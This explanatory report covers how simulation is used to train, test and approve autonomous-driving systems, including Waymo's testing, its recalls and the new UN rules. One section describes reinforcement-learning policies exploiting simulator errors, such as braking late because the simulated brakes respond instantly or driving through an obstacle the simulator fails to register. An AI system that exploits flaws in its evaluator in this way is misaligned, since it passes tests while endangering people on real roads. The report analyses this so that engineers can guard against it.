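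The policy could learn something from the rescuer's driving, because SAC and similar methods can use experience that another driver collected. Eysenbach and colleagues chose such a method partly so that their two policies could share data. As in imitation learning, the recordings would show where the rescuer's actions led, but not where the policy's own would have led.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. Even a cautious policy needs this experience in traffic, because another driver can put the car in danger whatever the policy does. A sharp cut-in may leave 1 second to respond, and a policy that was always rescued with 2 seconds left during training would never have faced that situation.

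A crash in a simulator harms nobody, so engineers have little reason to prevent one. They can let the policy crash, then restart it from moments before so that it practises the last 2 seconds. They can use the rescuer only on the road. What the policy learns still depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces the brakes, the tyres and the other driver.

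## How well simulated results match the road

No simulator reproduces everything about driving, but one is valid for a particular test if it reproduces whatever decides the outcome. When a barricade closes the whole road, the outcome depends on whether the policy detects the barricade, when it brakes and how well the tyres grip, and hardly at all on other drivers. When another car cuts in, it is usually easy to detect, and the outcome depends mostly on what its driver does next. A simulator with lifelike camera images and scripted traffic could therefore be valid for the barricade test but not for the cut-in. The images make no difference in either test for a privileged planner, because it gets the positions of objects directly from the simulator.

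Practitioners from several companies similarly thought, in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), that a simulator could be adequate for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the simulation-to-road gap, the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens on a real road. This gap can hide real failures and give testers false confidence when driving is easier in the simulator than on the road. It can also produce false alarms when driving is harder in the simulator, or when the simulator is simply wrong, and engineers then spend time on faults that the real car doesn't have.

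### Sensor images: the same obstacles in four set-ups

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) combined real and simulated parts in their tests to find out which simulated parts make results differ from those in the real world. They ran matched obstacle tests with a small indoor car, which carried a camera and a depth sensor, and with a virtual copy of it.

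| Set-up | Sensor data | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | simulated | real |
| Mixed reality | real, with simulated objects added | real |
| Real-world test | real | real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, motion-capture cameras measure the real car's position 100 times a second. The simulator moves the virtual car to the same place and renders what its sensors would detect there. The driving software receives this simulated data, and its commands move the real car. In mixed reality, the simulator renders only chosen objects, such as an obstacle, and a program pastes them into the real camera image. For the depth sensor, the program keeps the nearer of the real and simulated distances at each pixel, so a virtual obstacle hides whatever is behind it.

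The researchers tested two driving systems. One had separate perception, planning and control modules, and the other was a single network that turned camera images into driving commands. Such networks usually learn by imitation. The easiest course had two obstacles on straight sections. A harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it, and a third was in a different room with an unfamiliar background.

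Over hundreds of tests, driving varied less in full simulation than in the real world. Putting the real car in the loop made the motion more realistic but did not correct the errors in the images. Mixed reality came closest to the real-world tests and was the only set-up that reproduced the real failures. Overall, errors in the sensor data changed the driving more than errors in the car's motion did.

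That ranking came from a small car on a 4-metre track and may not apply to a full-size car. Errors in the simulated brakes and tyres would matter much more for a car stopping from 100 kilometres per hour on a wet road. Lambertenghi and colleagues also ran the driving software on the same workstation in every set-up, which made the comparison fairer but left out any delay from a slower on-board computer. Mixed reality also has a weakness for barricade tests, because the obstacle the policy has to recognise is still a computer rendering, even though the background is real.

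*Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier comparison of a small car with its virtual copy, was more encouraging about some tests. It identified configurations in which physical testing could be skipped, either because the outcome was the same in the simulator and the real world or because the network's uncertainty in the simulator helped to predict the real outcome.

### Vehicle dynamics and delay

A small timing error can determine whether a car hits an obstacle. Suppose a policy is driving a car towards a barricade at 15 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² when the car is 15 metres away. In a simulator whose brakes respond instantly, the car stops in 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.1 metres, 0.9 metres short of the barricade.

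On the real car, the braking command takes 0.2 seconds to pass through the computer and build up pressure in the brakes. The car travels another 3 metres in that time, leaving 12 metres in which to stop. It hits the barricade at

√(15² − 2 × 8 × 12) = 5.7 metres per second,

or about 21 kilometres per hour. Any delay longer than about 0.06 seconds would have caused a crash. A car that began braking gently 60 metres away would hardly be affected, so good agreement in ordinary driving wouldn't reveal the missing delay.

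In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) compared simulated and physical driving for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They trained it in simulation for 30,000 steps, then ran it on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The results below are for the training track and a smaller, unfamiliar one.

| Measure | Training track, simulated | Training track, real | New track, simulated | New track, real |
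|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 65.0 m | 65.7 m | 17.0 m | 18.8 m |
| Lap time | 32.8 s | 35.5 s | 12.9 s | 12.8 s |
| Mean steering angle | 0.30 rad | 0.22 rad | 0.36 rad | 0.31 rad |
| Total curvature of path | 274.6 | 207.5 | 119.1 | 86.6 |

How well the simulator appears to match reality depends on the measure. On the training track, the distance was within about 1%, but the lap took 8% longer. On the new track, the lap time matched almost exactly, but the distance was 11% longer. Curvature was about a quarter lower on the real car on both tracks, yet the car wove from side to side and regularly came close to the edge of the training track. The car drove at a constant speed, so these figures don't show whether the simulator models braking accurately.

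Evans and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the physical car, with a supervisor program that replaced any unsafe steering command. After about ten minutes, this policy drove more smoothly on the real training track than the one trained in simulation (a curvature of 86.3 compared with 207.5). They attribute this to avoiding the gap between simulation and the road. But training with the supervisor used a different reward, and it also produced a much smoother path in simulation (34.2 compared with 274.6), so much of the improvement probably came from the training method.

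In *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a way to include delays and real brakes in tests of a full-size car. Their example is a path-following controller that reinforcement learning adjusts to avoid pedestrians. They first connect the car's real control computer to a simulated vehicle. This hardware-in-the-loop stage can include transmission delays and reveal commands that no real car could follow, such as steering abruptly from one side to the other.

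Testers then put the controller in a real car on an open site. Satellite positioning tracks the car, and a virtual car copies its movements through simulated streets. The real car reacts to data from the virtual car's simulated sensors. In the barricade example, the real car's brakes would respond 0.2 seconds late, so the virtual car would hit the barricade, but the real car would stop in an empty space.

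Driving a real car on a test site while feeding it simulated sensor data would catch the delay missing from the simulation without risking a real crash. It wouldn't test whether the car's camera can recognise a barricade, since the sensor data are simulated. The tyres would also have the grip of the test site, which could be dry asphalt even if the simulated street is icy.

### How other road users react

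Simulating a cut-in accurately requires a realistic model of the other driver as well as the ego vehicle. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second when a car moves in 10 metres ahead at 15 metres per second. If that car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can avoid it by braking lightly, at (20 − 15)²/(2 × 10) = 1.25 m/s². If the other driver instead brakes to a stop at 5 m/s², that car travels another 22.5 metres. The ego vehicle then has 32.5 metres to stop and must brake at about 6.2 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop.

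The nuPlan scores described earlier also depended heavily on how the surrounding traffic behaved, but that comparison was between two traffic models, so it doesn't show how real drivers would have responded.

Chen and colleagues include a real pedestrian in the test by tracking the person's phone. The pedestrian walks in one open space and the car drives in another, and the simulator places both in the same virtual street. In the set-up they describe, only the car receives information about the other party. The pedestrian can't see the car coming, so the test captures how a person actually walks but not how they would stop or jump back to avoid it. A proper test of a cut-in would need the other driver to see the ego vehicle and respond to it.

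In their review, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues found that attempts to reduce the gap between simulation and the road concentrate on perception and on realistic scenarios and road users. They caution that greater realism doesn't establish that the driving system will behave the same way on the road, or pass and fail the same tests.

### Repeating the same simulated test

Even in the same simulator, a test can pass on one run and fail on another when nothing has changed. Software engineers call such a test flaky. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios ten times in CARLA with TF++, a driving policy trained by imitation. The outcome changed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%).

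The researchers counted an outcome as different if the number of any type of offence changed, so a run with one collision and a run with two count as different even though both fail. The share of scenarios that switched between passing and failing may therefore be lower than that figure.

Results varied most between runs when other vehicles were involved. Across the 96 scenarios, the number of collisions had an average standard deviation of 0.32 for vehicles and 0.03 for fixed objects. Barricade tests may therefore be more repeatable than cut-ins, although the figure for fixed objects is low partly because few scenarios put one in the car's path.

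One motorway cut-in produced six different outcomes in ten runs, so a single run would have missed most of them. In one run, the other car accelerated past the ego vehicle before cutting in, and the collision stopped the ego vehicle permanently. In another, the other car was still slightly behind when it cut in. The cars collided at a lower relative speed, and the ego vehicle recovered and finished the route.

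Osikowicz and colleagues traced most of the variation to the way CARLA sets up a scenario. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three observations. Tiny differences in the other cars' positions probably grew as the runs continued.

The same team ran 1,000 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a policy trained by PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Only three gave different outcomes over ten runs, so a driving simulator can be highly repeatable. The comparison doesn't show that policies trained by reinforcement learning are more consistent, because the policy and scenarios were different from those in CARLA.

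Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied changes between passing and failing in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They tested five combinations of simulator and driving system in CARLA and BeamNG, including rule-based drivers and TransFuser, an imitation-trained predecessor of TF++. The verdict changed in 1% to 74% of tests, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. The lowest rate came from a test limited to lane keeping.

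They also measured smaller changes by subtracting the lowest score from the highest across repeated runs. If the ego vehicle clears a bicycle by 0.4 metres in one run and 1.1 metres in another, the difference is 0.7 metres, even though both runs pass the test. For near-miss tests, this difference matters as much as a changed verdict, because a half-metre threshold would count only the first run as a near miss.

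Flakiness also affects searches for failures. When Amini and colleagues repeated every test and kept the worst result, random search found considerably more failures than when it ran each test once. A scenario that ends in a crash 10% of the time has a 65% chance of crashing at least once in ten runs. Researchers comparing search methods therefore need to give each method the same number of repetitions.

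Real traffic doesn't repeat exactly either, so variation between runs is not a fault in itself. Engineers can deliberately vary the other driver's reaction in a simulator and record the random seed so that they can reproduce any run. CARLA's variation, however, is unintended. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that it increased with collisions and with the load on the computer, neither of which is related to how drivers vary on the road.

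The simplest remedy is to run each scenario several times and report the share of runs that crash. To save time, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from a single run. Their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 82% to 96% in three set-ups. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and treating a result as more reliable if both produce it. This should filter out many random results, but if both simulators leave out the same brake delay, they will give the same wrong result.

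### How reinforcement learning exploits simulator errors

Delavari and colleagues list transfer from simulation to the road as an open problem for policies trained by reinforcement learning. Transfer is hard partly because training reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

In the barricade example, suppose the policy earns reward for speed. Discounting makes earlier reward worth more, so the policy gains slightly by holding its speed and braking late. With instant brakes, it can wait until it is just over 14 metres from the barricade without crashing, and more training brings it closer to that limit. The policy then avoids every crash in the simulator but hits the barricade in a car whose brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond.

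A policy that imitates a cautious driver who starts braking at 30 metres would be much less affected. After the delay, it would have 27 metres left and need to brake at only 4.2 m/s². Imitation learning has the weaknesses described earlier, but it doesn't search for the limits of the simulated brakes.

Errors in simulated traffic can have the same effect. If the other cars always brake for the ego vehicle, the policy can pull out in front of them without penalty and may learn to rely on their braking. The highway policy that Doreste and colleagues tested had similarly adapted to one predictable kind of traffic. Faulty collision detection could be worse. Osikowicz and colleagues report a known fault of this kind in CARLA 0.9.15. If a simulator failed to register contact with a thin chain across the road, driving through it would look like the best way past.

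Testing in the training simulator can't reveal any of these problems, because the test contains the same error. Choosing among many trained policies by their simulator scores adds to the bias, since a policy can score highest by exploiting a simulator error that the others don't.

Domain randomisation, a common defence against simulator errors, varies the simulator's settings between episodes. If the brake delay varies between 0 and 0.3 seconds and the policy can't tell which delay applies, it has to start braking at least 14.1 + 0.3 × 15 = 18.6 metres away to be safe in every episode. This protects only against errors in the settings that the engineers thought to vary. Testing with a different simulator or a real car in the loop can expose some of the others.

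### Reconstructed scenes and world models

Newer simulators build their scenes from recordings of real streets. In a common method, 3D Gaussian splatting, a program represents the street as many small, blurred, coloured shapes and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then render the street from a slightly different position. The images are more lifelike than those from a game engine, but they get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, which is a serious limitation for hazard tests because the car may need to swerve. Recordings also contain few sudden cut-ins.

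In *ReconDreamer-RL*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to solve both problems. They use a generative video model to repair images rendered from new paths, then use the repaired images to improve the reconstruction. They model moving vehicles separately from the background, so a program can change another car's path and make it cut in. The program rejects paths that leave the road, hit a third vehicle or are physically impossible for a car to follow.

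The policy learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning in these scenes. Its collision ratio in closed-loop tests was 0.077. RAD, an earlier method that also used reinforcement learning in reconstructed scenes, had a ratio of 0.238, and three imitation-trained models had ratios between 0.290 and 0.386.

The tests, like the training, took place in reconstructed scenes, so they can't reveal errors common to both. The vehicle model is one likely source of such errors. It calculates the car's next position from its speed, heading and steering angle, with no term for tyre grip, so a reconstructed street could look icy while the car handled as if the road were dry. Such a scene might show whether a policy detects a barricade, but it would be a poor test of whether the car can stop in time.

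A generative world model produces the whole scene by predicting the next camera images from recent ones and the car's next action. Think2Drive's world model instead predicted a simplified view from above. In principle, developers can use a generative model to create hazards that nobody has recorded, such as a wall across a familiar street. But recordings of normal driving contain very few crashes, so a model trained on them learns little about what should happen when a car hits that wall.

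Lifelike video is weak evidence that simulated results will match the road. A better check is to recreate a recorded real drive in simulation and see whether the policy detects the same objects and plans the same path in both. Developers also need to check that obstacles stay in place when they are briefly out of view, and that braking twice as hard halves the stopping distance. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out that sensor data generated by a model are still synthetic, even if the model learned their appearance from real recordings.

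The collision ratios for ReconDreamer-RL come from its own developers. *In the Driver's Seat* provides some outside evidence. The practitioners who took part said that techniques such as Gaussian splatting still have difficulty with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. These are judgements rather than measurements, but such difficulties matter at a closed road, where a barrier may be reflective or made of flexible tape.

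### Matching the average or matching the failures

Even when simulated and physical tests give the same crash rate, the crashes may occur in different scenarios. Suppose engineers run 100 scenarios on a test track and the policy crashes in 20. They run the same scenarios in two simulators.

| Result | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in simulator and on track | 4 | 18 |
| Crash in simulator only (false alarm) | 16 | 12 |
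| Crash on track only (false confidence) | 16 | 2 |
| No crash in either | 64 | 68 |

Simulator A gives the correct crash rate, 20%, but identifies only 4 of the 20 track crashes, the number expected by chance. Simulator B overestimates the rate at 30% but identifies 18 of them. If engineers fixed every crash they found in simulation, 16 of the track crashes would remain with simulator A and 2 with simulator B.

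When searching for failures, agreement on individual scenarios matters more than average agreement. A comparison of two policies may only require the simulator to rank them correctly. In the racing experiment, the policy trained with the supervisor had the smoother path both in simulation and on the real car, although the simulator did not accurately predict how smooth the real path would be.

Flakiness limits how well individual results can match. As an extreme case, suppose each of the 96 variable Bench2Drive scenarios had a 50% chance of success on every run. The overall success rate would typically vary by only about 2 percentage points between full benchmark runs, but any two runs would have different results on about 48 scenarios. Testers therefore need to repeat each scenario both on the track and in the simulator before concluding that its results differ between them.

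Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 94% reported some measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only image quality can't show whether better images lead to more accurate crash predictions.

Engineers also need to track-test some scenarios that the policy passed in simulation. If they test only the simulated crashes, they can find false alarms but not crashes that the simulator missed. In the example, a random sample of 20 passed scenarios would contain about four real crashes for simulator A and would have a roughly even chance of containing any for simulator B.

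## What simulation results can support in a deployment decision

Before a company lets a car drive itself on public roads with nobody at the wheel, it has to show that the car is safe enough. Simulation can supply much of the evidence, as part of an argument with five premises:

1. The scenarios cover the hazards that matter.
2. The simulator reproduces whatever decides their outcome.
3. The score marks unsafe behaviour as unsafe.
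4. The tested software is the software that will drive the car.
5. The estimated risk is below an agreed limit.

A safety case is such an argument in writing, with evidence for each claim. If one premise is false, the simulation results no longer show that the car is safe, although it may be.

### Why one failure can outweigh thousands of passes

*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds the harm done in a crash to the exposure formula used earlier. Summed over all scenarios X, this gives

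risk = Σ exposure(X) × P(crash | X) × harm(X).

No term in this sum can be negative, so if one term alone exceeds the limit, good results in other scenarios can't bring the total back below it.

Suppose the limit is one serious injury per 10 million kilometres, and the simulated car never stops for a chain across the road. If it meets such a chain once in 100,000 kilometres, and one collision in 50 seriously injures someone, chains alone cause one serious injury per 5 million kilometres. That is twice the limit, however many other scenarios the car passes. To show that the total is below the limit, the company needs evidence about every scenario that adds much to it, including any that nobody has thought of.

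The failure has to be credible, so engineers need to check that a competent driver would have stopped and that the same software also fails on a test track. It also matters how often the car would meet the hazard. If it met a chain only once in 10 million kilometres, chains would account for 2% of the limit. The company can also keep the car off roads with chains, so a failure may block only part of a release.

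### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the tests that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs before it removes the human driver in a new area. The test runs Waymo's perception, prediction and planning modules together, so the results are about a complete driving system and aren't evidence about a policy trained wholly by reinforcement learning.

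The test covers conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. In each conflict, Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a model of a human driver. The model's reaction time comes from recordings of attentive drivers, who react faster when a danger develops more suddenly. The comparison uses the model's best response out of braking only, swerving left and swerving right.

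This standard is demanding in some ways, because no real driver is always attentive or can choose the best manoeuvre with hindsight. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model reduced serious injury risk by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the model in every group. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the predicted probability of a serious injury reaches 5% in a collision between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo also gives the model faster reactions in the pedestrian and cyclist groups, which makes those groups harder to pass.

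Waymo tested the software for its San Francisco and central Phoenix service in more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of which included a pedestrian or cyclist. The software passed on both measures. Kusano and colleagues don't report the collision counts, so readers can't tell by how much it passed.

A group result can also hide individual failures. If the model crashes in 40 of a group's 400 scenarios and the software crashes in 38, the software passes, even if the model avoided 10 of those 38 crashes. Kusano and colleagues consider it impractical for the software to beat the model in every variation, partly because the model has hindsight. Under this rule, one failure doesn't block a release unless engineers look into it separately.

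### Coverage: chains, gates and closed freeways

Waymo's engineers build their list of scenarios systematically by combining road layouts, manoeuvres and types of road user, then comparing the result with crash databases and recordings of human driving. For San Francisco they added pedestrians breaking out of a crowd, scooter riders suddenly leaving a crosswalk, and a person jumping from the back of a delivery truck.

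To check the list, they reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each showing what might have happened if a test driver had not taken over. The list didn't cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included.

A quarter is a large gap for a list based on years of testing. Waymo responds that the list keeps growing because engineers add scenarios for whatever the test cars encounter. This works well for common hazards but slowly for rare ones, which may first appear after the cars start running without a human driver.

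Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, reported that Waymo's cars had had no collisions with fixed objects, which are common among human drivers. But Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), lists seven collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last in December 2024, and nobody was hurt in any of them.

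Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the barrier or responded to it, so they may include both perception and planning failures. The company had already identified the problem when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and every car had new software by 26 December. A formal recall of the old software followed in May 2025 and covered 1,212 vehicles. Waymo says the update made such collisions much less likely, but the recall report gives no rate.

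The 13,000 scenarios test responses to surprising behavior by other road users, so they provide no evidence about how the software handles chains. Kusano and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They describe the test as one of several methods, alongside hazard analysis and simulations that run new software on recorded drives. Those other methods identified the barrier problem before the regulator asked about it, but after cars had hit barriers on public roads.

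Closed freeway lanes caused more problems in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events of April and May. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car news site AutoSpies, gives the later incident counts from Waymo's filing.

| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix (six events) | temporary limits on freeway driving |
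| 18 May | drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco (seven cars) | new limits, a recall of 3,871 vehicles and a software update; freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | eleven closed-lane incidents | a ban in California, a halt on all US freeways and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo said the earlier incidents may have happened either because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, the car could have detected every cone and still driven between them if its planner treated the closed lane as an escape route. The 2022 tests could hardly have revealed this, because they covered city streets with speed limits of up to 30 miles per hour.

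### A simulator that errs on the side of caution

Most of Waymo's simulated conflicts use sensor data recorded on a test track, so they contain real sensor noise. Engineers can change the speed or position of the other road users to make a collision more likely. They create the sensor data artificially when a scene would be too dangerous or impractical to stage.

The simulator also includes computing delays. For each software module, it uses a running time that the real car exceeds only 5% of the time. This guards against part of the error in the earlier barricade example, where the simulated car responded too quickly.

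Waymo repeated the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software. In 95% of comparisons, the collision result for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the scenarios in that group. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so 1.5% is five or six collisions, and passing by only two or three collisions could be due to chance.

Before each launch, Waymo also runs about 70 scenarios on a test track, using soft dummies and the same software. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with the real car or further ahead, which means it doesn't slow down too early. These requirements are meant to ensure that any simulator errors overstate the risk of a collision.

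This is a sensible rule, but it compares total collisions, not individual scenarios. The track tests also use only dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, because the car has to be able to hit them safely, so the tests can't confirm the collision results for the 52% of scenarios where the conflict is with another vehicle.

Comparing the software with a human model in similar conditions can reduce the effect of some simulator errors. If the simulated road has too much grip, both should stop in too short a distance, and the comparison may still be fair. An error in the simulated sensors is less likely to cancel out, because the human model's reaction time doesn't depend on recognising an object in sensor data.

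### What the score counts, and when it stops counting

Collisions and predicted injuries are clear measures, but they don't capture dangerous driving in which the car hits nothing. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven closed-lane incidents behind its November recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still called the driving an imminent hazard, because people were working in some of the closed areas. A test of closed lanes should therefore count entering the lane as a failure, even if the car hits nothing.

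One new version of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions with pedestrians crossing the road than the previous version. The previous version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour to be more cautious and accepted it, since the software still met the standard. That decision may well have been right, but it went against the collision count. Recording the distance and speed of each pass would have shown how risky the previous version's passes were.

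When a simulation test ends matters as much as what it counts, because a car can do further harm after a collision. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA the following month, Cruise said its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

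A test that ends at first contact would record one collision here, caused by another driver. If the test estimates injury from impact speed, as Waymo's measure does for pedestrians, the estimate is the same whether the car then stays still or drives on. The test also does not check whether the car identifies what it has hit, whether it locates the person, or whether a remote operator can stop it from moving.

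Training can have the same gap, because a policy whose episodes all end at a collision never practises what to do next. Letting the episode continue doesn't fix this by itself, since rewarding the policy for progress after a collision encourages it to drive off. The reward would need to make staying still the best choice whenever someone might be under or near the car.

To test this, engineers could keep the simulation running for a minute after contact and vary where the person ends up. The simulator would then need to model a body against or under the car, and what the sensors detect of it. Kusano and colleagues describe a related difficulty with later collisions, in which a vehicle outside the original conflict hits the car after an emergency stop or swerve. They leave these collisions out because estimating them would require predicting how other drivers behave.

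A test can also end too early when the car has not hit anything. On 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a police officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. A test that ended with a pass as soon as the car stopped would have missed this failure. The same applies to a barricade, because the car has to keep track of the barricade even if a truck briefly blocks its view.

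### The software that drives the car

Waymo is well placed to show that it deploys the software it tests, because it owns every car, knows which software each one runs, and runs its collision-avoidance tests on the version it plans to release. Using the same scenarios for every version lets engineers see whether anything has got worse since the last one.

Driving software keeps changing, and a fix that passes its tests may not work on the road. In November 2025, Waymo updated its cars to stop them from illegally passing school buses, after validation that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes as successful. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents happened after the update. The inquiry has not reached a conclusion,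 and Waymo's fleet grew over that period, so the count alone doesn't show that the rate per car is unchanged.

Something similar happened with the freeway closures. All the affected cars had the June update by 29 June, but the incidents began again in October. The recall report doesn't describe how Waymo tested that update, so we can't tell whether the simulated closures were too easy or too few, or whether something else had changed. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covered the sixth. New sensors or computers can change how the same software behaves, so engineers can't assume that earlier results still apply.

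A driverless service includes more than the car's software. Part of the June remedy was to better identify planned construction zones in advance and to let remote staff help a car that had entered one. Simulating the driving software alone doesn't show whether notice of a lane closure will reach the car in time. Waymo would also have to test the people and messages involved.

### How much risk is acceptable

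Many proposals use human driving as the limit. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) requires the automated system to cause fewer injuries than human drivers at each level of severity x:

k × λ(x, system) < λ(x, human),

where λ is the average frequency of such injuries and k is a factor. With k = 2, the system would have to cause fewer than half as many. Checking each level separately prevents a large drop in minor injuries from hiding a rise in deaths.

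The framework excludes collisions that another road user caused through misconduct and that the system could not have prevented. This seems fair to the system, but the figure for human drivers needs the same exclusion, or the comparison favours the system.

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests can't be used to estimate λ, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur and Waymo deliberately leaves out many that are very easy or impossible for the human model. The share of scenarios that end in a crash is therefore not a crash rate. Random simulated driving could provide a crash rate. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per 800,000 kilometres, the rate for American drivers cited earlier, a company would need about 2.4 million kilometres without a crash. A large simulator can cover that distance quickly, but the result would be reliable only if the simulated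 traffic and mix of hazards were realistic.

Waymo therefore weighs twelve criteria together, rather than relying on a single number, when it decides whether to deploy (*safe to deploy*, 2025). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the company's general approach, which aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) turns this into guidelines for approving a launch, and describes the decision as an assessment of the risk that remains. Waymo acknowledges in *safe to deploy* that the industry has no agreed way to build a safety case.

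Using several criteria makes it less likely that a flaw in one test decides the outcome, but it also leaves more to judgement. An outsider can check whether a car meets a single limit. If there are twelve criteria and eleven look good but one doesn't, someone has to decide what to do. At Waymo, the person deciding works for the company that wants to launch.

### The UN regulation and the rules already in force

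The main purpose of new United Nations rules is to provide an outside check on this judgement. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

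The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, it will count as adopted and take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They must also have a safety management system, a safety case and a plan for monitoring the cars in service. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the test methods, including simulation, must be credible. A manufacturer would therefore need evidence, such as matched track tests, that its simulator is accurate enough to support its claims.

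Under the draft regulation described in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers would have to report critical and significant events to the authorities after launch, and the cars would have to record safety data. Reports and recordings of events on the road can reveal hazards that the scenarios left out. After a collision, the recordings would also help investigators reconstruct what the car did.

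The UN texts don't set one number that every car must reach. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the approach as an evidence-based argument instead. This avoids a fixed test that companies could train their software to pass, but it makes the outcome depend on how well the authorities can examine a simulator and a safety case. The international motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomes the rules as a beginning and cautions against treating them as final proof that the technology works.

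The European Union regulates automated cars under Regulation 2022/1426. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares it with UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping. Both aim for an absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. The EU rule also ties the risk limit to the conditions in which the particular system will operate. Human crash rates differ between a city centre and a motorway, so a robotaxi that stays on slow streets shouldn't get credit for avoiding motorway deaths.

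In the United States, much of the pressure on Waymo has come after deployment, through recalls and state permits. The California DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them entered a construction closure on 5 November and another tried to pass police vehicles on 6 November while they were slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates. Waymo could still test there with a human driver. To lift the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Simulated closures could be part of that evidence, but the agency has already seen the problem return after one round of corrections.
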